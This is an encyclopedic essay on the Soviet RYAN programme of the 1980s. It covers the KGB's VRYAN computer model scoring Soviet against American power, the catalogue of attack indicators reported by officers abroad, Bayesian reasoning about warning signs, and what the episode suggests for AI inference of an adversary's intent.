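# Computer Models of Strategic Warning, from the Soviet RYAN Programme to AI Inference of Intent

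## Strategic warning and the RYAN programme in outline

The RYAN programme was a Soviet intelligence effort to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack before launch. The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, announced it to its senior officers in May 1981 and kept it running until at least April 1989. KGB officers abroad watched ministries, military bases, blood banks and other sites for signs that Western leaders had decided on war. In Moscow, the KGB also ran a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power, on the theory that a weak Soviet Union would invite an attack. No attack came. Historians still argue about whether the programme made the early 1980s more dangerous, especially during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Writers on military uses of artificial intelligence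 have since treated the episode as a precedent.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice, days to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to attack. Tactical warning comes only minutes ahead, usually from satellites or radar, when the attack is already on its way. The distinction comes from American Cold War usage. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) recounts that US agencies assigned strategic warning to the intelligence services and tactical warning to the military, and that a 1979 directive from the Director of Central Intelligence defined "warning" to include only the strategic kind.

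The best-known failure of tactical warning came in September 1983. Imbrie and Buchanan's *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction* recounts how a Soviet satellite alarm reported five incoming missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to believe it. RYAN looked for something earlier and less definite, a plan to attack. A second sensor can confirm or contradict a reported launch, because a launch is a physical event. A plan exists in the heads and papers of a few people, who may not yet have made up their minds, and an outsider mostly sees its side effects.

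American usage has since loosened. Some writers now define strategic warning as six months to two years' notice and tactical warning as days to weeks, so a week's notice of a nuclear strike would be strategic in the old sense and tactical in the new one. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, recommends dropping both terms. For the Soviet case, the old distinction between warning before launch and warning after it is still the more useful one, because almost everything Soviet leaders could do about an attack depended on whether it had been launched.

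### Why Soviet leaders wanted earlier notice

Most published figures on Soviet warning times come from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), usually called the PFIAB report. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board wrote it as a top-secret review, and the US government released it in part in 2015. The Board read hundreds of documents, held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, and concluded that the Soviet fear of attack had been genuine. It also called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence, a qualification that later retellings tend to omit.

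Before the early 1980s, the Board estimated, radars on the edge of the Soviet Union gave about 13 minutes' notice of land-based missiles from the United States, and between 5 and 15 minutes' notice of missiles from submarines. New long-range radars in 1981, and satellites that covered all the American missile fields by 1983, raised those figures to about 30 minutes and a little over 15. Then, in late 1983, NATO began to deploy the Pershing II, a fast and accurate ballistic missile, in West Germany. By Soviet calculations this cut the notice of a first strike on Moscow to about 8 minutes, less than the radars had given against land-based missiles before the improvements began. (A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's forces or leaders before they can act.)

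The 8-minute figure rested on an overestimate of the Pershing II's range. Warsaw Pact sources put the range at 2,500 kilometres, but it was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites. Soviet leaders planned for the longer range, which would have let the missile hit the command posts around the capital with little or no warning.

The Board thought that probably no more than three Soviet political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that with the shortest warning, the General Secretary might have to give the order alone. In most circumstances the leadership would have had at most ten minutes to confer, agree and instruct the General Staff, probably while moving to a bunker. These leaders were old and ill, and three General Secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985.

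A few extra minutes of warning would have helped Soviet leaders decide how to respond, but nearly all other preparations would have benefited from days of warning. Soviet doctrine had long assumed that nuclear war would grow out of a political crisis and a conventional war, and the forces were arranged accordingly. About 95 percent of the missiles in silos could launch within minutes, but the bombers needed many hours and perhaps days to prepare. Only 15 to 18 percent of the missile submarines were normally on patrol or on the way there, and those in port might have needed several days. A surprise attack would have caught most of the bombers on the ground and most of the submarines in port.

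KGB headquarters assumed in its instructions of February 1983 that 7 to 10 days would pass between a preliminary NATO decision to attack and the strike itself, and that preparations would be visible during that time. A week's notice would have let the Soviet Union disperse its forces and shelter its leaders. It would also have allowed pre-emption, striking first in the belief that the other side is about to strike.

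It is not fully clear why the programme began when it did. In *A Cold War Conundrum*, a monograph for the CIA's historical centre, Fischer (1997) cites the memory of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941 and a KGB estimate from early 1981 that the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power, was turning against Moscow. But the alert came only a few months into Ronald Reagan's presidency, before his administration had settled its policies, and Fischer admits that the explanation is incomplete.

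### Two efforts under one name

The KGB developed its computer model in the mid-1970s and, according to the PFIAB report, was using it from 1979. The model processed some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. The score was therefore relevant to how tempted the United States might be to attack over the long run, but a fall in the score would not have shown whether anyone in Washington was planning an attack.

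The watch for indicators was a separate effort that began later. An indicator is an observable event that analysts take as a sign of preparations for an attack. After the May 1981 conference, the KGB told its residencies, its stations in foreign capitals, to look for such events and report them. Each report was supposed to cover what the United States and NATO were doing that month.

Popular accounts often merge the computer model with the indicators that agents reported on. Blank (2021), in *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, describes a single program, deployed in 1981, that modelled 40,000 factors "including 292 'indicators'" reported by agents abroad. This conflicts with the dates in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, in which Schaefer, Jones and Fischer present a large set of files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry that worked with the KGB on the programme.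 In those files the catalogue of 292 indicators dates from 1984 at the earliest, about five years after the model came into use, and in October 1983 a senior KGB officer was still describing seven binders of possible indicators. Fischer, commenting on the files, adds that neither service appears to have given the indicators numerical weights, and that attempts to process them by computer ran into software problems.

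The two efforts shared a purpose and a parent organisation, and some field reporting may have entered the model, though how much, if any, is unclear. The distinction between them still matters for anyone drawing lessons from the episode, because a fault in a weighted model of national power would need a different remedy from a fault in what officers abroad chose to report.

RYAN abbreviates the Russian *raketno-yadernoe napadenie*, "nuclear missile attack". The spelling RYaN follows the Russian more closely, since "ya" represents a single Cyrillic letter. VRYAN adds *vnezapnoe*, "surprise". Soviet and allied officials used these forms loosely, and Czechoslovak intelligence had its own, NRJAN. The Board used VRYAN for both the computer model and the collection drive, which probably contributed to the later confusion. It is clearer to use "VRYAN model" for the computer model and "RYAN programme"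 for the whole effort.

### Chronology

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | The KGB puts the VRYAN model into use | PFIAB report |
| May 1981 | Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Yuri Andropov, the KGB chairman, address a closed KGB conference; Andropov announces the RYAN programme | Fischer |
| November 1981 | Residencies in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and some other countries receive their first requirements | Fischer |
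| November 1982 | Brezhnev dies and Andropov succeeds him | PFIAB report |
| February 1983 | KGB headquarters sends the London residency a permanent assignment to uncover NATO preparations for a nuclear attack | Schaefer and colleagues |
| 7 to 11 November 1983 | NATO holds Able Archer 83 | Schaefer and colleagues, for the opening date |
| July 1984 | Viktor Chebrikov, by now KGB chairman, creates a new division to run the programme | Schaefer and colleagues |
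| April 1989 | Date of the last known monthly report | Schaefer and colleagues |

The Board placed the founding conference in late May 1981 on one page and in March on another. The other accounts agree on May.

The later entries are perhaps the surprising ones. The period of Soviet alarm that historians call the war scare was at its height from about 1982 to 1984, yet the programme kept growing afterwards. The Stasi began its own systematic collection only in 1985. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British, believed RYAN had begun to wind down by mid-1984, but he had lost access to the cables by then, and the East German files suggest otherwise.

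The monthly reports that Schaefer and colleagues published begin in August 1986, so none covers the autumn of 1983. For the earlier years, historians depend heavily on Gordievsky, who published the February 1983 telegram in English translation with a facsimile of only its first page. KGB annual reports and papers from Czechoslovak, Bulgarian and East German archives support his general account.

### How much a sign should count

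Suppose an officer reports something that would be likely if an attack were coming. How far should that raise anyone's estimate that one is? Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives the answer in a form short enough to use by hand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new sign is seen, and the posterior odds are the odds after taking it into account. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the sign is as evidence. It is the probability of seeing the sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A sign with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way, however alarming it looks.

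A colleague who normally wears a jumper to work turns up one morning in a suit, and we want to know whether he has a job interview. If he has an interview on one working day in 200, the prior odds are 1 to 199. If he wears a suit on 80 percent of interview days and on 4 percent of other days, for reasons such as funerals or client visits, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 4, or 20. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 20 to 199, roughly 1 to 10, so the chance of an interview is about 9 percent. The suit makes the odds twenty times higher, but an interview is still unlikely because interviews are so rare.

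The one day in 200 is the base rate, which is how often an event happens in a given period, leaving aside evidence about the particular case. People tend to neglect it because they see only the suit in front of them, not the other 199 days.

If the colleague also takes an unusually long lunch, and that has a likelihood ratio of 10, the odds rise to about even. But multiplying again is valid only if the second sign adds information that the first did not already imply. A funeral would explain both the suit and the long lunch. Similarly, a military exercise can produce troop flights, changed communications and busy headquarters all at once.

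American intelligence analysts saw that this applied to their own work. The CIA's *Theorem for Prediction* sets out the odds form of the rule and describes an experiment in which college students drew poker chips and judged the odds after each draw, so that researchers could compare their judgments with the calculated odds. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* treats strategic warning as a natural use of the rule, with imminent attack and no imminent attack as the two hypotheses, and proposes testing the method on past crises, using only the evidence available at the time. The experimenter knows which chips are in the bag, but nobody has a record of surprise nuclear attacks between superpowers from which to calculate a base rate, so the prior odds have to come from judgment.

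### Intent inference and the three views

Intent inference means estimating what an adversary plans to do from its visible actions and statements, for example by working out why it moved bombers to an airfield overnight. Counting those bombers is a separate task that establishes what the adversary could do. The Soviet Union and the United States both tried to infer intent in the 1980s, and both had trouble. In 1984 American analysts wrote that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States. The Board later judged the analysts overconfident because they had very little intelligence on what those leaders thought.

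AI intent inference uses software for part of this work. Such a system might take in satellite images, intercepted messages, shipping records and official statements, then estimate the probability that an attack is being prepared or rank possible explanations for what it has detected. It counts as strategic warning because it is meant to produce its estimate before any launch.

People who draw on RYAN to judge computer models of strategic warning hold three views. One is that the modelling itself increased Soviet fear by turning false assumptions into figures that looked objective. Blank presents this to the Pentagon as a warning. Another is that the fault lay with leaders who already expected an attack and with institutions that, in Gordievsky's account, required officers abroad to send alarming reports they did not believe. The third is that the Soviet failure is a poor guide to current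 technology, and that AI, with far more data and better methods than the KGB had, can warn earlier and more accurately.

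## The KGB computer model and its score of relative power

Most of what outsiders know about the VRYAN model comes from about four pages of the report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. Those pages describe the scale KGB analysts used to judge whether a score was safe or dangerous, but they give no formula and list none of the individual data items. Outsiders therefore know the model's outline fairly well but have to guess at much of its arithmetic.

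### What went into the model

In the late 1970s the KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, that it could no longer assess the balance between the superpowers without a computer model. Western science and technology were advancing, and relations with the United States had become harder to judge. The Politburo approved the idea.

Military and economic specialists built the model around its 40,000 elements. Each element had a weight that set how much it counted towards the total. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, with help from prominent economists and from military experts elsewhere in the government. The State Planning Committee, which drew up the Soviet economic plan, contributed classified figures on the state budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program reprocessed the data continually, so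 analysts could check the balance at any time. The Politburo is said to have received monthly reports based on the model.

The Board had heard that the elements reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists considered decisive in the Second World War. The Planning Committee's figures fit that description. Labour, raw materials and money help determine which side can still replace its tanks in the third year of a war, but they would matter much less in a nuclear exchange that might be over in a day. A model built on the lessons of 1941 to 1945 would have measured strength for a long industrial war, while the KGB was worried about a sudden missile attack. It is hard to say how far this criticism applies, because the elements presumably included nuclear forces too, and no outsider knows how heavily the model weighted them.

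### The scale from 40 to 70

The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100. The table lists the values the Board reported. The middle column is 100 divided by the score.

| Soviet score | American power as a multiple of Soviet power | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.4 | Safe, with a desirable margin |
| 60 | 1.7 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | 2.2 | The score by 1984 |
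| 40 | 2.5 | Critical threshold, with dangerous inferiority below it |

KGB analysts evidently thought the Soviet Union would be safe with only three-fifths of American power. At first some of them expected the score to improve as Soviet technology progressed, but it fell.

The score of 45 is the only actual result the Board gave, and it dated the figure "by 1984". It gave no score for 1983, so any account that puts the score at 45 during Able Archer 83 goes beyond the evidence. Because it gave no starting score either, the published figures don't show whether the Politburo saw a mildly disappointing decline over five years, say from 47 to 45, or one that would have looked like a collapse, say from 60 to 45.

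If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership were supposed to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The next passage in the released text is about the Soviet Union launching a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling that low. The officials who declassified the study removed the words immediately before that clause, so a reader cannot tell whether the Board was reporting one source's claim, endorsing it or questioning it. The surrounding text gives some reason to doubt the claim, since the Board found no sign that the model was part of any military operational plan or that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on its results.

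### An invented example

A much smaller model shows how such a score behaves. All the numbers here are invented, and a weighted average is only the simplest formula that fits the description. Suppose the model has three components instead of 40,000. The Soviet economy is 40 percent the size of the American one, Soviet military power is 80 percent of American military power, and Soviet technology stands at 30 percent. The analysts give the economy a weight of 0.5, military power 0.3 and technology 0.2. Then:

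score = (0.5 × 40) + (0.3 × 80) + (0.2 × 30) = 20 + 24 + 6 = 50

On the KGB's scale this is below the safe level but well above the critical one. Now suppose a different team of analysts thinks military power matters most and swaps the first two weights:

score = (0.3 × 40) + (0.5 × 80) + (0.2 × 30) = 12 + 40 + 6 = 58

With these weights, the Soviet Union counts as almost safe, although no new information has been added. More extreme weights would move the score further. A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components, so with these ratios the choice of weights alone could produce any score from 30 to 80, a range that includes every threshold on the KGB's scale.

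The GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, and the KGB gave very different impressions of Soviet relative power, though they may not have disagreed. In October 1980 an internal GRU document referred to an "approximate parity" that the United States and NATO were trying to upset. A few years later the KGB's score stood at 45. Both assessments could have been reasonable, because the GRU was writing about the strategic balance of forces, while the KGB's score also counted the economy, where the Soviet Union was much weaker.

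Across 40,000 elements, small errors in individual weights would have tended to cancel out, since some would be too high and others too low. But a mistaken assumption that affected thousands of weights, such as an exaggerated view of how much heavy industry contributes to victory, would have skewed the score however many elements the analysts added.

The example also shows that American economic growth could lower the score. With the original weights, if the American economy grows by 10 percent and everything else stays the same, the Soviet economy falls from 40 to about 36 percent of the American one (40 ÷ 1.1), and the score drops from 50 to about 48. Because the scale holds American power at 100, American growth appears as Soviet decline. A few years of strong growth in American civilian industry would bring the Soviet Union closer to the critical threshold, even if the United States had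 done nothing hostile.

Suppose instead that the American president secretly decides to attack in two weeks' time. The economies, arsenals and laboratories are the same size as before, so the score stays at 50.

### How a measure of power became a warning of attack

The analysts inferred intent from relative power because they assumed that decisive American superiority might lead to an attack. A 1988 American intelligence estimate, which the Board quoted, attributed this assumption to a widespread Soviet belief that clear American superiority was "inherently unstable".

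The computer therefore dealt with only one of the two parts of the reasoning, calculating how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind. The analysts believed that falling behind would bring on an attack before they entered any data. The total included political factors, some of which may have concerned American attitudes, but the published description treats them as ingredients of national power. Nothing in the description suggests that the model could have produced a result that counted against the analysts' belief. If the score had fallen to 35 and no attack had followed, an analyst could still have said that the danger existed and the Americans had not yet acted.

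There was reason to doubt the premise at the time. The United States had been the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a greater superiority than it could hope for in the 1980s, and it had not attacked the Soviet Union. Having twice an opponent's overall power also does not make it safe to attack. The Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons in the late 1970s, and the size of the American economy would not have protected the United States from them.

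The Board touched on this problem when it tried to work out what the model might have shown. It cited American computer simulations "approximating the VRYAN model", in which a surprise attack left Soviet forces able to deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. These simulations measure a first strike's chances of success more directly than a score of national power does, but the KGB built its scale for a different purpose. The Americans who ran them could also hardly have reproduced the KGB's model if, as the Board admitted, it did not know the data elements. The simulations are therefore weak evidence of what the Politburo read each month. Even by their figures, Soviet forces could still have delivered about 1,500 warheads, which any American president would have had to consider.

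Yuri Andropov once drew a different conclusion from American strength. In 1981, the year he launched the RYAN programme, he privately told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. As Schaefer and colleagues recount, he thought they wanted military superiority to "check" the Soviet Union and then declare "checkmate" without fighting. He added that he might be wrong. On this view, a falling score would still have been bad news, but it would have pointed to political blackmail rather than a surprise attack, and the sensible response might have been to negotiate or repair the economy.

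Press accounts tend to omit the premise and treat the result as a measured risk. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* describes a program intended to give an empirical assessment of the risk of an American first strike. The KGB did want such an assessment, but the empirical part was the comparison of power. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* went further, stating in its headline that the program helped the Soviet Union decide when to launch a nuclear war. The Board is partly responsible for this reading, because its executive summary describes a program that would warn when Soviet weakness might justify a pre-emptive Soviet attack. Its main text instead says the model's main function was to detect weakness that might tempt the Americans to strike.

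### How good the evidence is

American intelligence obtained details of the model only in the spring of 1987, about eight years after the KGB reportedly began to use it. The source's name is blacked out. CIA analysts then judged it "likely" that the model existed and thought it might have contributed to the war scare. By 1988 the intelligence agencies were more confident, and in their joint estimate they called the information on VRYAN reliable and consistent, though incomplete. Very few people could read that estimate, and the discussion of VRYAN was in an annex with even tighter restrictions, which left few analysts able to challenge it.

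The Board worded its description of the model carefully, using "reportedly" five times, including in the sentences about the scale and the monthly reports. Quoting the study can easily remove this caution. Business Insider, for example, quotes the statement that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare as a finding of the study. But the released text has a deletion directly before those words, and the deleted text may well have attributed them to a source.

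Gordievsky's account provides some further support. He reported a "large computer model" that calculated the correlation of forces by giving numbers and relative weights to military, economic and psychological factors, a method close to that of the VRYAN model. But Schaefer and colleagues quote him as placing it in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB. He may have heard about the same model and got its owner wrong, or the ministry may have had its own. The second possibility is plausible, since the ministry could have had good reasons to want one.

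Americans had also heard about computerised Soviet assessments before 1987. On 23 November 1983, less than two weeks after Able Archer 83 ended, US defence and intelligence officials circulated an article called "In Pursuit of the Essence of War". It described a Soviet method that "cataloged and computerized" the correlation of forces, and claimed that the results were highly objective. The article makes it more believable that Soviet officials would build and trust such a model, but it does not show that the KGB had one with 40,000 elements and a threshold at 40.

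Fischer comes closer to independent confirmation. He writes that the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate prepared its gloomy estimate of early 1981 with a computer program developed several years before. The dates fit the VRYAN model well, although he does not name the program. But his information may have come from the same source as the Board's. Greenewald (2020), in *The 1983 War Scare in US-Soviet Relations, Undated (circa 1996)*, records that a paragraph about the 1981 estimate in Fischer's earlier article for the CIA became public only in March 2020. That delay suggests the paragraph drew on a classified source. If Fischer and the Board both relied on that source, their agreement adds little confirmation.

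Soviet documents on the programme are scarce. When Fischer wrote his comments for Schaefer and colleagues, none had come out since the cables that Gordievsky published. Those cables told officers abroad what to look for, and there was no reason for them to describe a computer in Moscow. The East German files mention a Soviet attempt to track the world balance by computer, but they also record doubts about whether Soviet computing projects would ever work. These files are more consistent with a model that existed but had technical trouble than with one that had run smoothly since 1979.

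The KGB probably had a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power. The evidence is weaker for the 200 employees, the thresholds and the score of 45, which all depend on intelligence reporting that outsiders cannot examine. They should count as reported figures until a Soviet document confirms them.

### Whether the Politburo believed the score

The Board said it did not know how far the model influenced the Politburo's thinking, but it suspected that the approach particularly appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had formal training as engineers. They might have found a model that was presented as scientific and reduced a confusing strategic balance to a number highly credible, especially when they were already worried about a surprise attack. This is plausible, but it is inferred from their education, and the released text does not quote any leader discussing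 the score.

Ideology may have had as much to do with it. Fischer notes that Marxist theorists in the 1970s regarded the correlation of forces as scientifically based and historically ordained, and expected the shift in Moscow's favour to last. A computer that measured it would not have seemed strange to someone who accepted this, but the results would have been a shock because they contradicted the theory. They also count slightly in the model's favour, since its operators had hoped for improvement and reported decline.

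The model, which had 40,000 weighted elements, could have influenced policy without leaving much trace. Only a few Politburo members discussed security, so a monthly report that impressed three or four of them might have mattered a great deal. But those members had other ways of learning that the Soviet Union was falling behind. According to the Board, a group of technocrats persuaded Andropov that the country would keep losing ground to the United States in economic power and scientific expertise. In February 1981 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told a group of mid-level officers that the economy was doing poorly because of bad harvests, bad planning and a general lack of discipline.

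The score's effect is therefore hard to separate from that of the decline it measured. If the score added anything, it was probably a definite threshold. Advisers can warn that a country is falling behind but cannot say in which month it becomes unsafe, while anyone reading a monthly report can see the score drop below 40.

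## The KGB's attack indicators and how they were reported

Officials in Moscow compiled the figures behind the VRYAN score, but KGB officers abroad had to watch for the indicators in person, for example by checking whether a ministry's car park was full on a Sunday. Most of them were new to this kind of work. Two former East German intelligence officers, cited by Fischer, said that before the 1980s the Warsaw Pact had left the search for signs of war to military intelligence.

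Yuri Andropov set the task in two speeches to KGB officers, on 25 March and 25 May 1981, telling them each time not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research institute that collects declassified documents, published excerpts from both speeches after they were found in the KGB's Ukrainian archive. The two dates may explain the Board's confusion over when the founding conference took place.

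### The telegram to London

KGB headquarters sent the London residency its detailed instructions on 17 February 1983. The telegram went to the head of the residency, Arkadi Guk, under his cover name, Yermakov. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky* recounts that Gordievsky carried it out of the embassy in his pocket and gave it to his British handler.

Headquarters attached seven immediate tasks and thirteen prospective ones. According to the National Security Archive, Guk's officers had until June or September 1983 to find out where government leaders would go in a war, where the civil defence shelters were, how much blood the blood banks held and what church leaders were doing. Two other tasks, which began at once and had no end date, were to monitor the government bodies and counter-intelligence services that would take part in a nuclear war and report at least every two weeks.

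The tasks with deadlines seem meant to establish a baseline. An officer cannot tell that a blood bank is unusually full without knowing how full it is in an ordinary month. But a single survey does not show how much the stock varies over a year, so an officer could not tell from it whether a later rise was unusual.

The residency also had to redirect its existing agents and recruit new ones, giving high priority to service and technical staff at government and military sites. Another attachment explained how NATO would probably go to war, including the five levels of American military readiness. Headquarters expected the attack to come in great secrecy, "under the guise of maneuvers, training", which made any large NATO exercise a possible cover for it.

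### The catalogue of signs

The KGB was still working out what to look for months after it sent the telegram. In early October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that the KGB had made no central decisions yet, according to a Stasi (1983) record of their talks. The record's covering letter is dated 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began. That date is weak evidence of any alarm because the letter only forwards notes dated 4 October, although Schaefer and colleagues thought the timing might be significant.

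By August 1984 the KGB had a catalogue to share with the East Germans. The catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), covers politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. It has about 250 numbered entries, just over half of them political or military. Some 60 are general measures, and the rest are specific signs of those measures. One general measure is an extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main advisory body on defence. The signs listed under it include the arrival of former presidents in Washington and a large number of official cars in the White House car park. An officer who counted cars would still have to infer that they meant a meeting and that the meeting was about an attack.

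The better-known figure of 292 indicators comes from a later document, the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986). The 292 may be an expanded Soviet list or the East Germans' own version. East German intelligence said in the report that it could cover 226 of them, or 77 percent, though to varying degrees. "Cover" probably meant that it had an agent or a listening post in a position to notice the sign. Fischer points out that the coverage figure does not show whether anyone had found signs of war.

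The table gives five entries from the catalogue. The innocent causes are illustrations.

| Sign | What the KGB hoped it would reveal | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Many official cars in the White House car park | The president and his advisers are discussing an attack | Budget talks, or a crisis in Latin America |
| Staff working on evenings and Sundays, with more cars than usual outside their offices | Departments are preparing the decision | A deadline for new legislation |
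| A mass campaign for blood donors, especially outside the big cities | The authorities expect heavy casualties | A seasonal shortage |
| Mass slaughter of livestock and long-term storage of the meat | The government is building up food reserves | A drought that makes animal feed too expensive |
| Closure of the largest museums | Curators are moving works of art to safety | Repairs, or a strike |

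The KGB's compilers knew that some signs had ordinary explanations, but they did not always treat those explanations as reassuring. They wrote that museums might close "under the pretext of repair work", so an officer who saw repairs under way could not have ruled the sign out. They also listed troops kept in training areas under the pretext of an exercise. The catalogue is inconsistent about exercises, since two entries exclude activity connected with NATO's large command exercises while another counts extensive exercises as a sign of attack.

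The KGB could also have caused some of the signs itself. The catalogue includes closer surveillance of Soviet citizens, new travel restrictions on Soviet representatives and the expulsion of Soviet officials. Any Western security service might have taken these steps if it noticed KGB officers watching ministries and trying to recruit their staff. Residencies could therefore expect to see more of these signs as they worked harder on RYAN.

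Other entries were much better indicators. Loading nuclear weapons onto US Air Force bombers that were not on alert, or hurriedly sending two or three missile submarines out of their Scottish base, would have few innocent explanations. Schaefer and colleagues argue that the full catalogue makes the programme look more rational than the shorter list Gordievsky published. This is fair, but the best signs were mainly the responsibility of the GRU, the military intelligence service, which was supposed to monitor the readiness of Western forces. The KGB was supposed to find the political decision to attack, which is much harder to see from outside.

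The CIA's *Study in Indications Methodology* reports that American analysts had also kept a similar list earlier in the Cold War. It contained 123 types of action that a communist country might take if it intended to go to war. Kryuchkov seems not to have known this. In October 1983 he excused the KGB's slow progress by saying that even the Americans had not finished such work.

### Why the KGB counted what it could see

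In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, went to East Berlin to explain the RYAN programme. Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, recorded Shapkin's view that the services should first try to obtain Western documents on preparing and carrying out a surprise attack, and use the list of indicators where they could not.

In practice, the KGB and the East Germans had to rely on the list because neither had an agent with access to an American decision for war. The East Germans admitted this in 1986. Fischer, commenting on the files for Schaefer and colleagues, says they relied on what officers could see and count instead of messages from people who knew what the leaders intended.

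Shapkin also noted that about a third of American nuclear forces were always on high alert, so the United States could attack without first taking every measure on the list. He therefore wanted the list to include only measures that were essential to an attack. Few of the civil defence and economic signs would have qualified, since a president could order a launch without, for example, closing museums.

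The two services had good agents at NATO headquarters, who supplied detailed knowledge of the alliance's alert procedures. Those procedures were meant to give NATO enough warning to defend itself against a Warsaw Pact attack, which could have reassured the KGB. But according to Fischer, the two services declared that NATO's system of "crisis management" could serve an attack as well as a defence. That is true of almost any military headquarters. Because they interpreted the system this way, some of their best intelligence on NATO could not reduce their suspicion.

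### The memory of 1941 and mirror-imaging

The KGB's list looks old-fashioned. Much of it would suit an age when states needed weeks to mobilise their armies and prepare their people for war. Fischer thinks Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941 helps explain this. Germany had taken months to assemble its army near the border, and the KGB research institute that drew up the list, having little experience of warning, may have relied on the lessons of that invasion.

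The civil defence signs on the list could help only if an American president planning an attack chose to protect the population at the expense of secrecy. He might have had good reason to fill the shelters and blood banks first, because he would have expected thousands of Soviet warheads in return. The compilers had retaliation in mind, since they listed medical care for the population after a "nuclear counterattack". But they also assumed that the attack would be a surprise, and slaughtering cattle and moving bankers into shelters would have given it away.

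Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary would prepare as one's own side does, probably shaped the list too. Fischer sees it in the entries on stockpiling fuel and slaughtering cattle, which match how the Warsaw Pact itself would have prepared. East German officers were also told to look for prominent people and their families moving suddenly into secure accommodation. At the time, East Germany was building bunkers for its own political, military and intelligence elite, including five dispersed command centres in 1983.

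The watchers had some real evidence that American leaders had similar plans. They discovered two presidential aircraft with equipment designed to work in a nuclear war, part of a programme to keep the US government running. The aircraft showed that Washington had prepared for a nuclear war, but not whether it planned to start one, since a country expecting to be attacked would have wanted them just as much.

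### From the street to Moscow

Shapkin gave the best description of the reporting system to the East Germans in August 1984, when parts of it were still only plans. An officer under diplomatic cover received about five pages of explanation, one or two tasks in each of the five areas, and rules on what to report immediately and what to save for a monthly report. According to Wolf, the KGB withheld the full catalogue from him partly for secrecy and partly to "avoid boilerplate language". Presumably headquarters feared that officers would copy the catalogue's phrases into their reports.

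If this officer had seen an unusual number of cars outside the State Department on a Sunday and decided to report them, his message would have gone directly to the head of KGB foreign intelligence and, at the same time, to the unit that supervised him. The division created in July 1984 would then have dealt with it. That division was to have a duty section with two people on every shift, a section to monitor the indicators, one to judge whether events amounted to a crisis, and one for coordination. Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, wrote that some information from the programme also appeared in daily briefing books for the Politburo.

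The KGB set aside 300 posts for the programme, including 50 for the new division. Fischer writes that the KGB had filled those 50, but Wolf's note says only that it had reserved them. Fischer also finds that the KGB had trouble recruiting and training people who could do warning work.

Shapkin wanted equipment that would transmit and evaluate the reports in real time, and the KGB had changed its research and purchasing plans accordingly. His own remarks suggest this was ambitious. After looking at the East Germans' computers, he warned from Soviet experience that a project might never be put into practice if its designers had not first solved the problems of logic, software and compatibility. The note attributes this warning to Shapkin, although Schaefer and colleagues treat it as Wolf's sneer at Soviet computing. Fischer finds no sign that the two services ever overcame their trouble with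 software and algorithms.

Fischer found no evidence in the East German files that either service had ranked the indicators, weighted them or devised a way of adding them up. The files also do not show how many indicators would have amounted to a warning of attack, whereas the VRYAN model had a critical threshold. If 30 of the 292 indicators were present one weekend, two duty officers on a night shift would apparently have had no rule for deciding whether that was normal, and better software would not have supplied one. They would have had to rely on their own judgment or on what their superiors already believed.

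### Gordievsky's vicious circle

Gordievsky described RYAN as a "vicious circle" of collection and assessment. Headquarters required officers abroad to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, was then alarmed by what it read, and demanded more. A London officer might think a poster appealing for blood donors was unimportant but report it because his instructions mentioned blood. Once several residencies had done the same, an analyst in Moscow would see what looked like a pattern across NATO and ask for more reports on blood. He might never learn that the officers had thought the posters unimportant.

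The telegram and the KGB's annual reports for 1981 and 1982 confirm that headquarters gave the subject high priority. Headquarters' concern about boilerplate suggests it knew that officers might just report what it had asked them to find. But outsiders have no field reports from 1983 to compare with what the officers privately thought, so the evidence for how often they sent alarming news they did not believe is largely Gordievsky's word.

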